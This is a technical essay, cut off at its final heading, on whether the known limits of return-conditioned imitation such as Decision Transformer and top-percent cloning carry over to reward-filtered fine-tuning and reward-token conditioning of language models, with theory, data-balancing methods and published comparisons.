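# Whether the limits of return-conditioned imitation carry over to reward-filtered language model training

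## Return-conditioned imitation and its language model counterparts

Return-conditioned imitation trains a decision-making system on records of past behaviour. The system learns to predict the next action in each situation, given how well the whole attempt turned out. After training, a user specifies a very good outcome, and the system predicts the actions that would go with it. The method comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions to collect reward. It is appealing because it replaces that field's less stable algorithms with ordinary prediction, which is simpler.

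Developers of language models use a method closely related to return-conditioned imitation. They sample many responses from a model, keep the ones that score well, and train the model on those. Return-conditioned imitation has some well-documented faults in control problems, such as simulated robots and video games. It is less clear which of these faults carry over to language models, and the answer affects how strongly one should expect training on high-scoring responses to push a model towards whatever its reward measures.

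### Policies, trajectories and returns

Suppose a map has a start A, two junctions B and C, and a goal G. The only roads are one-way: A to B, A to C, C to B, B to G, and B back to A. A walker receives a reward of −1 at every stop before the goal and 0 at the goal, so shorter routes score higher.

The walker's rule for picking a road is its *policy*. A policy is usually a probability distribution over actions for each situation, or *state*. Tossing a coin at A and again at B is also a policy, though a poor one. One complete run, with all its states, actions and rewards, is a *trajectory*, and the total reward of a trajectory is its *return*. The route A, B, G has a return of −2, and the route A, C, B, G has a return of −3. The coin-tossing walker takes each of these routes a quarter of the time, and otherwise goes back to A at least once before reaching the goal.

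In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns by acting and observing the results. In *offline* learning, it must learn from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, possibly from mediocre policies. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, call this the harder setting because the learner cannot explore or collect more feedback. Traditional value-based methods estimate the future reward of each state or action and pass these estimates backwards from step to step. They can work very well, but errors spread along with the estimates, and a policy that favors the highest estimates tends to favor ones that are too high.

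### Asking for a high return

Return-conditioned imitation avoids value estimates altogether. It has three steps:

1. Label each recorded trajectory with its return.
2. Train a model to predict the action in each state, given the state and the return.
3. At test time, give the model the current state together with a high return, and carry out the action it predicts.

Suppose we train a model on thousands of the coin-tosser's walks. If the model is at A and we ask for a return of −2, it goes to B, because every walk with that return began that way. If we ask for −3, it goes to C. The model can pick out the best route in the training data even though no expert produced any of the walks.

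Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the general rule. With unlimited data, the learned policy is

π(a | s, R) = β(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

Here β is the *base policy*, which produced the data, and R is the return that the user requests in state s. The fraction is how often R follows action a in that state, divided by how often R follows from that state in general. At A, the coin gives B a probability of 1/2. A return of −2 follows half of the moves to B but only a quarter of all walks, so the new probability of B is 1/2 × 1/2 ÷ 1/4 = 1. The formula also shows that the result depends on what researchers call coverage. If the base policy never takes an action, β is zero for that action, and its probability stays at zero whatever return the user requests.

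The idea first appeared in work on agents that gather their own data, under names such as "Upside Down RL". Chen and colleagues brought it to offline learning and to the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Their Decision Transformer reads a trajectory as one sequence that lists the reward still to come, the state and the action, in that order, for each step. Training teaches it to predict only the actions. To use it, an operator enters a starting state and a target return, which works much like a prompt. After each action, the program subtracts the reward just earned from the target.

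Decision Transformer's results attracted a lot of attention. On simulated locomotion tasks, where a score of 100 matches an expert, it averaged 74.7, against 63.9 for Conservative Q-Learning, a strong value-based method of the time. The gap was far larger in a small grid world where the agent earns a reward at a door in the third room only if it picked up a key in the first. After training on 10,000 random trajectories, Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and Conservative Q-Learning 13.3%. This task deserves some weight in a comparison with language models because its reward arrives only at the end, as the reward for a written answer usually does.

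Chen and colleagues also tested a simpler related method, percentile behaviour cloning, called *top-percent cloning* here. Behaviour cloning is plain imitation with no return label. The percentile version sorts the recorded episodes by return and imitates only the top X percent of the data. In the key-and-door world it did as well as Decision Transformer, at 95.1%. On eight locomotion and reaching datasets, cloning the top 10% scored 56.7 on average, about the same as Decision Transformer, while cloning everything scored 39.5.

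Top-X% cloning did badly where data were scarce. With 1% of the available recordings of the video game Pong, top-10% cloning scored 2.5 on a scale where a professional player scores 100, and Decision Transformer scored 106.1. A conditioned model can still learn something about the game from the bad episodes, which a filter discards. Chen and colleagues also point out that the only way to find the best percentage to keep is to try the resulting policies in the environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

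### Text generation as a decision process

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and we can describe this in the same vocabulary. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (Zhu, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) defines the state as the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and an action as the choice of the next token. The next state is the old text with the new token added, so the current state and action fully determine it. When the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit, the whole sequence receives a score.

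A trajectory is then one whole response, and its return is that single score. The score may come from a *verifier*, a program or procedure that marks a response right or wrong, or from a *reward model*, a model trained to predict human or expert judgement. No reward arrives before the response ends, so the reward still to come is the same at every token. One label at the start of a plain text response is therefore enough, whereas Decision Transformer has to update its target after every step.

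Language model agents, however, call tools and act on the results, sometimes for hundreds of steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an episode in which an agent searches for papers, reads one and runs an experiment. Each new state is the old context plus the agent's action and the tool's output. The agent does not control that output, so its action alone may not determine the next state. Even a sandboxed computer can behave differently on a second run. *EvoCUA* (2026), a paper on an agent that operates a desktop computer, sometimes restores a failed run to the moment before the agent's mistake, and has to check that the restored machine matches the original.

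### The two counterparts

*Reward-token conditioning* directly adapts return-conditioned imitation to language models. A developer labels each response with its reward, trains the model on labelled responses of every quality, and then prompts it with the label for high reward.

*Filtered fine-tuning* corresponds to top-percent cloning. A developer samples responses, keeps those with high reward, and trains on them with the standard next-token loss. Many papers call this rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Manning's textbook chapter *Rejection Sampling* traces that name to computational statistics, where it means drawing samples from a distribution that is easy to sample from and keeping only those that pass a check. The chapter describes the method as one of the most widely used and least documented in its area.

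When the reward is only pass or fail, reward-token conditioning on a pass and filtered fine-tuning both imitate the tokens that the base policy chose in responses that passed. A perfect learner with unlimited data would end up with the same policy either way. However, reward-token conditioning also trains on failures, under their own label, while filtered fine-tuning drops them.

Reward-filtered language model training closely resembles top-percent cloning, but there are differences. Top-percent cloning ranks all episodes in one list, while a language model filter usually works prompt by prompt. For example, one recipe in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* generates 16 trajectories for each hard question and keeps the two with the highest reward, a keep fraction of one eighth. A more important difference is that the base policy is usually the model itself. An offline learner in control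 has only the data it was given, whereas a language model developer can draw more samples at any time, including from the improved model, and so run a second *round* of sampling, filtering and training.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the best-known early version for language models, ran in rounds. It used about ten worked examples to prompt GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to reason its way to answers. It kept the reasoning that reached the correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and sampled again from the fine-tuned model, repeating this until performance levelled off. For training questions the model failed, *STaR* also gave it the right answer as a hint. With this addition to training, accuracy on a test of commonsense questions reached 72.5%, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

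Several variants followed in 2023, and *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) fits most of them into one template of sampling, weighting by reward and retraining. Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) trains several times on each batch of samples and raises the reward threshold each time, much as one might lower X in top-percent cloning. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning in the narrow sense, which Yuan and colleagues introduced for school mathematics, is a single round with a correctness check. RAFT keeps the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Meta did something similar with a reward model to train the chat versions of Llama 2, before turning to policy-gradient reinforcement learning, which raises or lowers the probability of fresh samples according to their reward. Singh and colleagues used a simplified ReST with pass-or-fail rewards on competition mathematics and programming,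 and found that it beat fine-tuning on human-written solutions.

### Filtered fine-tuning in 2026

This crude method is still used even though reinforcement learning on language models has become routine. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes it as a standard way to train language model agents. The basic procedure has hardly changed. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) drew 19,200 responses from a small model, 192 for each of 100 counting problems of mixed difficulty. A verifier checked the final number, and after exact duplicates were removed, 7,961 correct responses became the training set.

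Reward-filtered fine-tuning often serves as a warm-up for reinforcement learning. *T²PO* (2026) collects the base model's own attempts at tasks such as shopping on a simulated website, keeps the trajectories whose final score passes a threshold, and fine-tunes on them before reinforcement learning begins. The stated purpose is to reduce malformed actions so that the later stage starts from usable data. Too many passes over the filtered data damaged the model's reasoning and held back the reinforcement learning.

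Computer-use agents, which work through screenshots, mouse clicks and typed commands, are trained in the same order of stages. *EvoCUA* trains its agent first on about a thousand high-quality trajectories, then on tens of thousands of successful runs with the redundant steps masked out, and finally on the agent's failures. It calls this last stage reinforcement learning, although the method it describes in most detail trains on pairs of better and worse actions and is not a policy gradient. In *CUA-Master*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds of fine-tuning on verified trajectories, which grew to about 115,000, and then used reinforcement learning on about 12,000 tasks. The trajectories came from mixed sources, though, including reconstructions from instructional videos and retries in which an annotator model, normally a stronger one, described what had gone wrong.

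Filtering can also come after reinforcement learning. *MintAct* (2026), which trains another visual agent, uses reinforcement learning to produce one specialist for each kind of environment, then fine-tunes a single model on the specialists' successful runs. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) filters between two stages of reinforcement learning. The first-stage model attempts each question four times, and a fresh copy is then trained on about a million filtered examples.

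In some of this work, the samples come from a different model. *Marathoner* (2026) fine-tunes a 9-billion-parameter model on 40,820 successful trajectories from the much larger Kimi K3. It uses the usual filter, which counts a run as a success only if it passes every test. But a model trained this way learns its teacher's habits as well as the effect of the filter, so its results are weaker evidence of what filtering alone can do.

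The filters also select for more than reward. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a weather-reporting agent, keeps at most two fully correct trajectories per question, with priority given to those with fewer errors, fewer turns and shorter text. The number of trajectories to choose from depends heavily on the base model's success rate. A version with 4 billion parameters earned full credit with the required tool on 31.7% of samples, compared with 55.0% for one with 27 billion.

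### Two suspected limits

Return-conditioned imitation can fail for two reasons. First, where outcomes depend partly on chance, a poor decision sometimes earns a high return, and training on high returns copies the decision even though the good luck may not recur. Second, Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that return-conditioned imitation cannot in general do stitching, even with infinite data. Stitching means building a better trajectory from parts of different recorded ones that pass through the same state, which value-based methods can do.

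Both limits affect how strongly filtered training pushes a model towards high reward. To the extent that a filter selects for luck, it improves nothing that will happen again. If training cannot combine the good parts of different responses, the model stays close to what the base policy could already produce in a single attempt. Under both limits, a model would gain less from a good reward but would also have less chance to exploit a flawed one, which would be a reason to consider filtered training the more cautious choice. But a developer who can draw new samples each round, in a setting where the next state is certain, works under very different conditions from someone with a fixed set of robot recordings. If the limits mostly disappear under those conditions, so does this reason to consider filtering more cautious.

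## What one round of filtering does to a language model

Consider one prompt and one round of filtered fine-tuning with a deterministic verifier, which always gives the same response the same mark. Next-token training pulls a model towards the distribution its examples came from, and here the examples came from the base policy with the failures taken out. With unlimited samples and a perfect learner, the result is

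π₊(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × 1[y passes] / p(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is a whole response and π₀ is the base policy. The term 1[y passes] equals 1 if y passes and 0 if it fails. The success rate p(x) is the share of the base policy's responses to x that pass, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

An exact round removes the failures and keeps the relative probabilities of the correct answers. Suppose the base policy writes one correct solution 16% of the time, a different correct solution 4% of the time, and a wrong one 80% of the time. Its success rate is 20%, so after an exact round the model writes the first solution 80% of the time and the second 20%. The first is still four times as likely as the second. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, point out that among all distributions that always pass, this one is the closest to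 the base policy in KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Filtering doesn't screen out bad habits such as repetition when the verifier checks only whether the answer is correct. In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers to medical questions. Training on the most repetitive correct answer to each question led to lower accuracy and longer responses than training on a randomly chosen correct answer.

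### The change to each token

A language model never chooses a whole response at once, so the filter has to act through individual tokens. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, and Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, both write the update for a single choice as

π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

Here s is the text so far and a is the next token. V(s) is the chance that the base policy, continuing from s, ends with a pass, and Q(s, a) is that chance after it writes a. The update multiplies each token's probability by Q(s, a)/V(s), the chance of a pass after the token divided by the chance before it. This is the general rule for return-conditioned imitation, with "pass" as the requested return.

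Multiplying these factors along a whole response gives back the first formula. The chance of success after one token is also the chance before the next, so the intermediate chances cancel. This leaves the final chance, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, divided by the initial chance, p(x).

Suppose a model starts half of its solutions to a problem with algebra and the other half with a diagram. Algebra leads to a correct answer 30% of the time and a diagram 10%, so the overall success rate is 20%. After one round of filtering, the probability of algebra is 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.2 = 75%, and the probability of a diagram is 25%.

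After an exact round of filtering, the model still picks the worse opening, a diagram, a quarter of the time. If the update changed only the opening, the success rate would rise from 20% to just 25%. But the update also changes every later token, so solutions that begin with a diagram now end correctly too. That opening was worse only because of mistakes the base policy tended to make afterwards, and the filtered model no longer makes them.

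Russo proves that, in general, the relative improvement from a single choice equals the squared ratio of the standard deviation of Q to its mean. In the example that is (0.1 / 0.2)², or one quarter, which matches the rise from 20% to 25%. Where no token makes much difference to the outcome, the probabilities hardly change. In a correct response of 500 tokens with p = 0.2, the factors multiply to 5, an average increase of about 0.3% per token. An exact learner would capture all of these small changes, but a real one may not.

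### A guarantee that plain text satisfies

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give conditions under which return-conditioned imitation delivers the return that a user requests. With unlimited data and a perfect learner, they prove that

requested return − average return earned ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

The symbols have the following meanings:

- H is the number of steps in a trajectory. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1.
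- ε is the largest chance, at any step, that the next state or the reward departs from what a fixed rule would predict from the current state and action. If ε is 0, nothing in the environment is random after the start.
- α measures coverage. From every starting state, the base policy must earn exactly the requested return with a probability of at least α.

The proof also needs the program to lower the target by each reward as it arrives, which Decision Transformer does.

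With 100 steps, α = 0.1 and ε = 1 in 10,000, the bound allows a shortfall of 12 out of a maximum return of 100. With ε at 1 in 1,000, it allows a shortfall of 120, which is more than the maximum return, so it guarantees nothing. A little randomness therefore matters a great deal when trajectories are long or the requested return is rare. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also construct small problems in which the shortfall is about as large as ε/α permits, so at least that part of the bound is not an artefact of the proof.

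Their third theorem covers top-percent cloning, which is closer to filtered fine-tuning. Let g be the return that separates the top fraction ρ of all trajectories from the rest. A policy that imitates only that fraction earns, on average, at least g minus the same quantity, ε(1/α + 2)H². The only change is that α is now the lowest probability, across starting states, that the base policy earns a return of at least g.

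In plain text generation, the starting state is the prompt and the threshold is a pass, so α is the success rate on the hardest training prompt. After the prompt, nothing is random except the model's own choice of tokens, so ε = 0. The whole bound is then zero, however long the response and however rare a pass, as long as α is above zero. An exact round reaches full success on every training prompt with p above zero, just as the first formula implies. (Tools that respond unpredictably, or a verifier that makes random errors, would push ε above zero again.)

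Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, describe a ceiling on the standard form of return conditioning: it does no better than the best trajectory in its data. This can be a serious limit in control tasks, where the best recorded trajectory may be mediocre. With a pass-or-fail verifier, the best trajectory for a prompt is a correct answer, which already has the highest possible score. In the ideal case, then, neither luck nor the inability to stitch trajectories together keeps a model from full success on the prompts it trained on. Problems arise where real training falls short of this ideal.

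### Prompts without a single success

When p(x) is zero, the filter keeps nothing from that prompt, so the model learns nothing from it. Brun and Sun have to exclude such states from their analysis because the update would otherwise divide by zero.

A language model gives every token some probability, so an exact zero is rare. Developers create zeros when they restrict sampling, as Singh and colleagues did by drawing only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step. But a small probability p of passing the filter often has the same effect as a zero. The chance that none of n samples passes is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01, that is about 37% with 100 samples and 72% with 32.

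In practice, filtering often removes every sampled answer to some prompts. Singh and colleagues drew 32 solutions per problem in each round and ended up with at least one correct solution for about 5,000 of their 7,500 competition problems. Zhong and colleagues drew ten answers to each of roughly 8,300 medical questions from a 7-billion-parameter model and got no correct answer for more than 500 of them.

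More sampling can considerably shrink the group of prompts for which the model produces no correct answer. In *DART-Math* (2024), Tong, Zhang and colleagues sampled repeatedly from DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a mathematics model. With more than 100 samples per problem, it found a correct final answer to 90% of a 500-problem test set, and with enough samples, to over 99%. These figures may overstate how many problems it can solve, because the check covers only the final answer and some correct answers may follow from bad reasoning. Still, many prompts that yield no correct answer in a small batch have a low success rate, not a zero one.

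Another option is to give the model the correct answer as a hint, as *STaR* did for questions the model had failed. Singh and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments and found many more solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning.

### The cost of rare successes

The guarantee of full success whenever p is above zero is limited because p can be extremely small. Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrate this with a deterministic problem in which the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of steps. The first decision leads to one of two branches. On the better branch, each step can give a reward of 1, but the base policy takes the rewarded action only one time in ten. On the worse branch, each step can give a reward of only 0.5, but the base policy takes the rewarded action half of the time.

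To earn a return of 1 on the worse branch, the base policy needs two rewarded steps, which has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. On the better branch it needs only one, which has probability 0.1. Conditioning on a modest return therefore produces a policy that leans towards the worse branch. Only a return above H/2 singles out the better branch, because the worse branch cannot reach it. The base policy earns such a return with probability at most 10^(−H/2), so finding one 20-step trajectory that does takes on the order of ten billion samples. A value-based method only needs data on each individual step, because it can calculate the value of a long run of good steps that never appears in the data.

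The same group found a milder version of the problem in simulation. A point moved around a plane and received a reward of 1 for each step inside a goal region and −1 for each step in a ring around it. The recordings came from a biased random walk, which usually lost more in the ring than it gained at the goal. Return-conditioned methods never learned to earn a positive return, although nothing in the environment was random. They had less trouble when the ring carried no penalty, and did well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal.

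Suppose solving a text problem involves 20 independent choices, such as which case to treat or which identity to apply. The base policy gets each one right half of the time, and a single mistake ruins the answer. The success rate is then 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million, so a developer who draws 100 samples will almost certainly keep none. Most of those samples contain around ten correct choices, but the filter gives no partial credit, so that information is lost.

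The problem depends on the base policy's reliability as well as on length. If the policy gets each choice right 90% of the time, p rises to about 12%, and 100 samples yield about a dozen correct answers. This helps explain why filtered fine-tuning works at all on responses of hundreds of tokens. A capable model gets most tokens right easily, and only a few determine the outcome.

### Imperfect fits and new prompts

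Real training uses a finite dataset and a model that cannot match it perfectly. Russo shows that the trained model's success rate differs from that of the exact target by at most √(MΔ/2). Here Δ is the model's excess loss over a perfect fit, summed over a whole response, and M reflects any mismatch between the states in the successful training data and those the new policy visits.

Small errors per token add up. An excess loss of 0.0001 nats per token comes to Δ = 0.1 over 1,000 tokens, and with M = 1 the bound then allows a loss of about 22 percentage points. This is a worst case, not a forecast, but it shows why a model can be very close to the filtered distribution on each token and still make mistakes in a long answer.

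Russo sets M to 1 for text generation, since the tokens written so far fully determine the state. This is right for a single prompt. When a developer pools data from many prompts, some mismatch returns, because the filter keeps mostly responses to easy prompts, while the trained model has to answer all of them.

Kruszewski and colleagues describe filtered fine-tuning as minimising the forward KL divergence from the target to the model. This loss is large when the model gives too little probability to correct responses in the data. It is much less sensitive to probability the model gives to wrong responses, which the data never contain. When the fit is imperfect, the model therefore tends to spread its probability over all the correct answers and some of the wrong ones.

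In theory, more data reduces error slowly. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' analysis, the error from limited data shrinks with the fourth root of the number of trajectories kept, so halving it could take 16 times as many trajectories. They do not know whether this rate is the best possible.

None of these results covers prompts outside the training distribution, and even on new prompts of a familiar kind, performance depends on how well the model generalises. In one test, Singh and colleagues ran a single round on competition mathematics with three times their usual number of solutions per problem. The resulting model solved 40.3% of the test problems on its first attempt, far below the nearly complete success that an exact round would give on training problems with p above zero. Still, 1,000 training problems were enough for a significant gain on the test set, so the model must have learned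 something more general than the answers to those problems.

### How easy prompts crowd out hard ones

If a developer draws n samples for every prompt and pools the ones that pass, each prompt x contributes about n × p(x) training examples, where p(x) is the model's success rate on that prompt. With 100 samples per prompt, a prompt with a success rate of 0.9 contributes about 90 examples, and one with a rate of 0.01 contributes about 1. The model then trains mostly on problems it could already solve.

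With limited training and parameters shared across prompts, the prompts with the most examples have the most influence on the result. A perfect learner with unlimited training would reach the same result whether a prompt had one example or ninety, because the target for each prompt depends only on that prompt.

Tong and colleagues found this skew in MetaMathQA, a popular collection of synthetic solutions sampled from GPT-3.5. The hardest problems were the largest difficulty group in the original training set, but rejection sampling produced no correct solution for 51.1% of them, and their solutions made up only 10.5% of the synthetic data. The skew is weaker on grade-school mathematics, where most problems are easy enough to yield plenty of correct solutions.

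The simplest remedy is to cap the number of solutions kept per problem. Singh and colleagues kept at most 10, out of 32 samples for mathematics and 64 for programming, to avoid overfitting on easy problems. A cap does not add examples for hard problems. With 32 samples, a prompt with p = 0.01 still yields only a third of an example on average. Singh and colleagues do not report a run without the cap, so its effect on their results is unknown. They found the largest gains on problems that the base model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Problems below 25% gained less, as one would expect if they supplied few examples.

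Tong and colleagues went further and sampled more from hard problems. Their *Uniform* method keeps sampling until every problem has 40 correct solutions. *Prop2Diff* makes the number of correct solutions proportional to the share of attempts that fail, up to 192 for the hardest problems. Both stop sampling a problem after a maximum number of attempts. The table shows roughly what each method would collect from an easy and a hard problem without that limit.

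| Method | Examples at p = 0.9 | Examples at p = 0.01 | Samples needed at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 samples each, no cap | 90 | 1 | 100 |
| 32 samples each, cap of 10 | 10 | 0.3 | 32 |
| Uniform | 40 | 40 | 4,000 |
| Prop2Diff | 19 | 190 | 19,000 |

Tong and colleagues found that both rebalancing methods did better on average across six mathematics benchmarks than ordinary rejection sampling with the same number of examples, about 590,000. The improvement therefore came from the mix of examples rather than their number. Prop2Diff still needed at least one synthetic solution for each easy problem to keep the model good at easy questions. DeepSeekMath-7B-RL generated all the solutions, and most of the models trained on them were different models, so these results are evidence more about the composition of filtered data than about self-improvement.

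*DAST* (2025) applies the same idea to a model's own samples, drawing more attempts for questions it estimates to be difficult. Other methods also make use of failed attempts. Zhong and colleagues search each failed response for a point where the model had already reached the right answer, cut the response there, and have the model give its final answer. This takes less compute than generating a new response, but it uses the known answer to decide where to cut, so the new examples no longer follow the simple conditional distribution. It also yields nothing when the model never mentioned the right answer. The full method improved average performance by up to 10.9%, but it also filters out repetitive reasoning, so rebalancing accounts for only part of the gain. *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (2025) adds models' successful corrections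 of their own failed attempts to the training data, and reports substantial gains for models that work with images and text.

A very tight cap on correct solutions per problem can work when correct answers are plentiful. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) drew 64 solutions per problem, kept only the first correct one, and filled the rest of the training set with failures, which their method also learns from. On grade-school problems this reached 79.6% accuracy, versus 75.4% with uniform sampling from all solutions. The cap changed both the balance between prompts and the ratio of successes to failures, and other experiments in the paper show that this ratio has a strong effect on its own. On harder competition problems, the cap helped less in the early rounds, when the model was right so rarely that discarding any correct solution was a loss.

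## Conditioning a language model on reward tokens

When the reward is pass or fail, a perfect learner would learn the same policy from reward-token conditioning as from filtered fine-tuning. Any advantage of one over the other therefore has to come from how real models learn.

### The method step by step

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, developed an influential version for language models. They wanted GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to continue web text without toxic language. Their method repeats this cycle:

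1. Sample a continuation for each training prompt.
2. Score each continuation. In this case, a commercial toxicity detector supplied the reward.
3. Add the results to a pool of all earlier samples, sort the pool by reward, and cut it into five groups of equal size.
4. Assign a special token to each group, and put that token in front of the prompt.
5. Train on all five groups equally with the next-token loss, plus a penalty on KL divergence from the original model.
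6. Put the token for the best group in front of every prompt, sample again, and go back to step 2.

After training, the user supplies the token for the best group, which holds the top 20% of the pool. A model that had learned perfectly would then imitate the same text as a model trained only on that 20%. Using more groups makes the request more selective. When Lu and colleagues did this, toxicity fell further and the language became slightly worse.

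They sampled 25 continuations per test prompt and recorded the toxicity score of the most toxic one. The average of these scores across prompts fell from 0.527 for the original model to 0.196. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method, reached 0.218, and its text was less fluent by an automatic measure.

### Scores, phrases and written feedback

Quark's tokens express a rank within the pool. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) describes *conditional alignment*, which writes the reward model's score into the prompt as an ordinary number. SteerLM (Dong and colleagues, 2023) also uses numbers, but gives separate ones for attributes such as helpfulness.

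Other methods use words instead of new tokens. *Chain of Hindsight* (2023), by Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, trains on positive and negative responses with cues such as "good" and "bad". *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), by Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, introduced ALT, which keeps Quark's five groups but replaces the tokens with phrases from "very toxic" to "nontoxic". On the toxicity test, ALT scored 0.082, compared with 0.148 for Quark. A likely reason is that a pretrained model has already learned something about the word "nontoxic" but has to learn a new token from scratch.

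Lloret and colleagues also report 62% less toxicity than PPO, but this figure is probably too high. The toxicity detector had changed since 2022, lowering the same Quark model's score from 0.196 to 0.148. They rescored Quark but used PPO's old score. If PPO's score had dropped by the same proportion, the reduction would be about 50%.

They then trained a 6-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred ALT's summaries to PPO's half of the time, but preferred Quark's to PPO's only 36% of the time. ALT used 19,000 training prompts and PPO used 116,000, but ALT drew 96 samples for each prompt, so it needed fewer prompts but not necessarily less computation. Lloret and colleagues also found it crucial to rank the summaries of each post separately. If summaries of all posts were ranked together, the best label would partly reflect how easy a post is to summarise,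 which would teach the model little about writing a better summary.

Labels can also be added to pretraining data. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak and colleagues (2023) used a reward model to label segments of the pretraining text as good or bad. Training on the labeled text gave the best trade-off between avoiding unwanted content and keeping the model capable among the five objectives they tried, which included filtering the text. It reduced unwanted content by up to a factor of ten.

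More recent work has moved towards free-form feedback. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, places ALT in the same line of research as the *feedback-conditional policy* from *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Luo and colleagues had GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, write a short review of each response. They put the review before the prompt and trained the policy to produce the reviewed response. At test time, they put a favorable review before the prompt.

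Lloret and colleagues had tried something similar with GPT-3.5 as the reviewer, but the trained model did no better than the one they started from. They noticed that GPT-3.5 sometimes gave contradictory feedback on the same summary and was more consistent when it had to choose from a fixed list. The later attempt may have succeeded because it used a better reviewer, though the tasks and models also differed.

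### Comparisons with filtering and policy gradients

Three groups have compared conditioning with both filtering and policy-gradient training.

Hu and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model and about 100,000 existing responses with reward model scores. The filter kept responses with above-average scores. GPT-4 rated the resulting models' answers to 160 prompts from 1 to 10. Conditional alignment took 65 hours of GPU time, compared with 27.5 for filtering and 730 for PPO.

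Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, trained Llama 2 models on grade-school mathematics. Their filtered model went through two rounds of sampling and training, and then generated the data for conditioning. They labelled each step of a solution "[GOOD]" if at least half of the continuations sampled from that step reached the right answer, and "[BAD]" otherwise.

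Luo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. They first compared filtering and conditioning offline, on fixed data. They then had the conditioned model generate new responses and collected new reviews after each batch. The policy-gradient baseline was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each response against others to the same prompt. GPT-5-nano supplied both GRPO's rewards and the written reviews, so neither method had a better source of feedback.

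| Experiment | Starting model | Filtering | Conditioning | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, rating out of 10 | 6.45 | 6.05 | 7.06 | 7.02 |
| Havrilla and colleagues, accuracy of 7B model | 41% | 48% | 45% | 43–46% |
| Luo and colleagues, accuracy, fixed data | 27.0% | 30.4% | 28.8% | – |
| Luo and colleagues, accuracy, fresh samples | 27.0% | – | 38.7% | 38.4% |

In both mathematics experiments, filtering did slightly better than conditioning in direct comparisons. Conditioning won by a wide margin only in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, where the filter was weak. It kept everything that scored above average, while the conditioned model was asked for a score five standard deviations above average. The gap may therefore come from the more demanding request and not from the extra training examples. Human raters also ranked conditioning level with PPO and ahead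 of filtering, but they judged richness, clarity and tone, and did not check whether the answers were true.

Luo and colleagues' results suggest that fresh samples matter more than the choice between filtering and conditioning. Conditioning gained 1.8 percentage points from fixed data and another 9.9 once the model could generate its own training data. They did not train a model with filtering on the same number of fresh batches, so it is unclear how much of the second gain depends on the written feedback.

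### What the bad examples contribute

Low-reward responses can be useful when they share something with good ones. A toxic sentence still has normal grammar, and a wrong solution may contain correct algebra. Lu and colleagues found signs of this when they trained Quark on the best group alone. Toxicity fell from 0.194 to 0.115, but the text became much less fluent, and the share of distinct two-word sequences dropped from 0.79 to 0.43. They suspect the model overfitted to the small set of top examples.

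Another version dropped the tokens and trained only on the best group, which amounts to filtered fine-tuning with a KL penalty. Its toxicity was 0.263, worse than the full method's. A token that appears in front of every example carries no information, so this version should have behaved much like the one that trained only on the best group but kept the token. Puzzlingly, their scores were far apart. Something else about the runs probably differed, which makes this weak evidence that tokens beat filtering.

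Bad examples that add little useful information still take up training time and model capacity. Havrilla and colleagues tested this with labels on whole solutions. The model that generated the data solved 17% of test problems. A conditioned model reached 18% when good examples outnumbered bad ones by 10 or 100 to one, but only 15% when the numbers were equal. In their main experiment, the model often wrote "[BAD]" and then continued with valid steps to the correct answer, so it had apparently not learned what the labels meant.

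Luo and colleagues also used equal numbers of right and wrong responses, and their model did learn the difference. On a standard set of 500 competition problems, it solved 68.5% when the prompt contained a favorable review and 17.1% when it contained a harshly critical one. The filtered model solved 69.2%, so training on so many wrong responses lowered accuracy only slightly. The better result could be due to their base model, which was newer and stronger than Llama 2, or to the written reviews, which carry more information than a two-way label.

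A conditioned model can also serve several purposes. When the requested review mentioned superfluous code, 74.3% of the answers contained code, compared with 22.7% under a purely favorable review. A filtered model has only one target, so a developer who wants a different style has to filter and train again. However, this flexibility has little value in the many applications that need only the best answers.

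### Choosing the target

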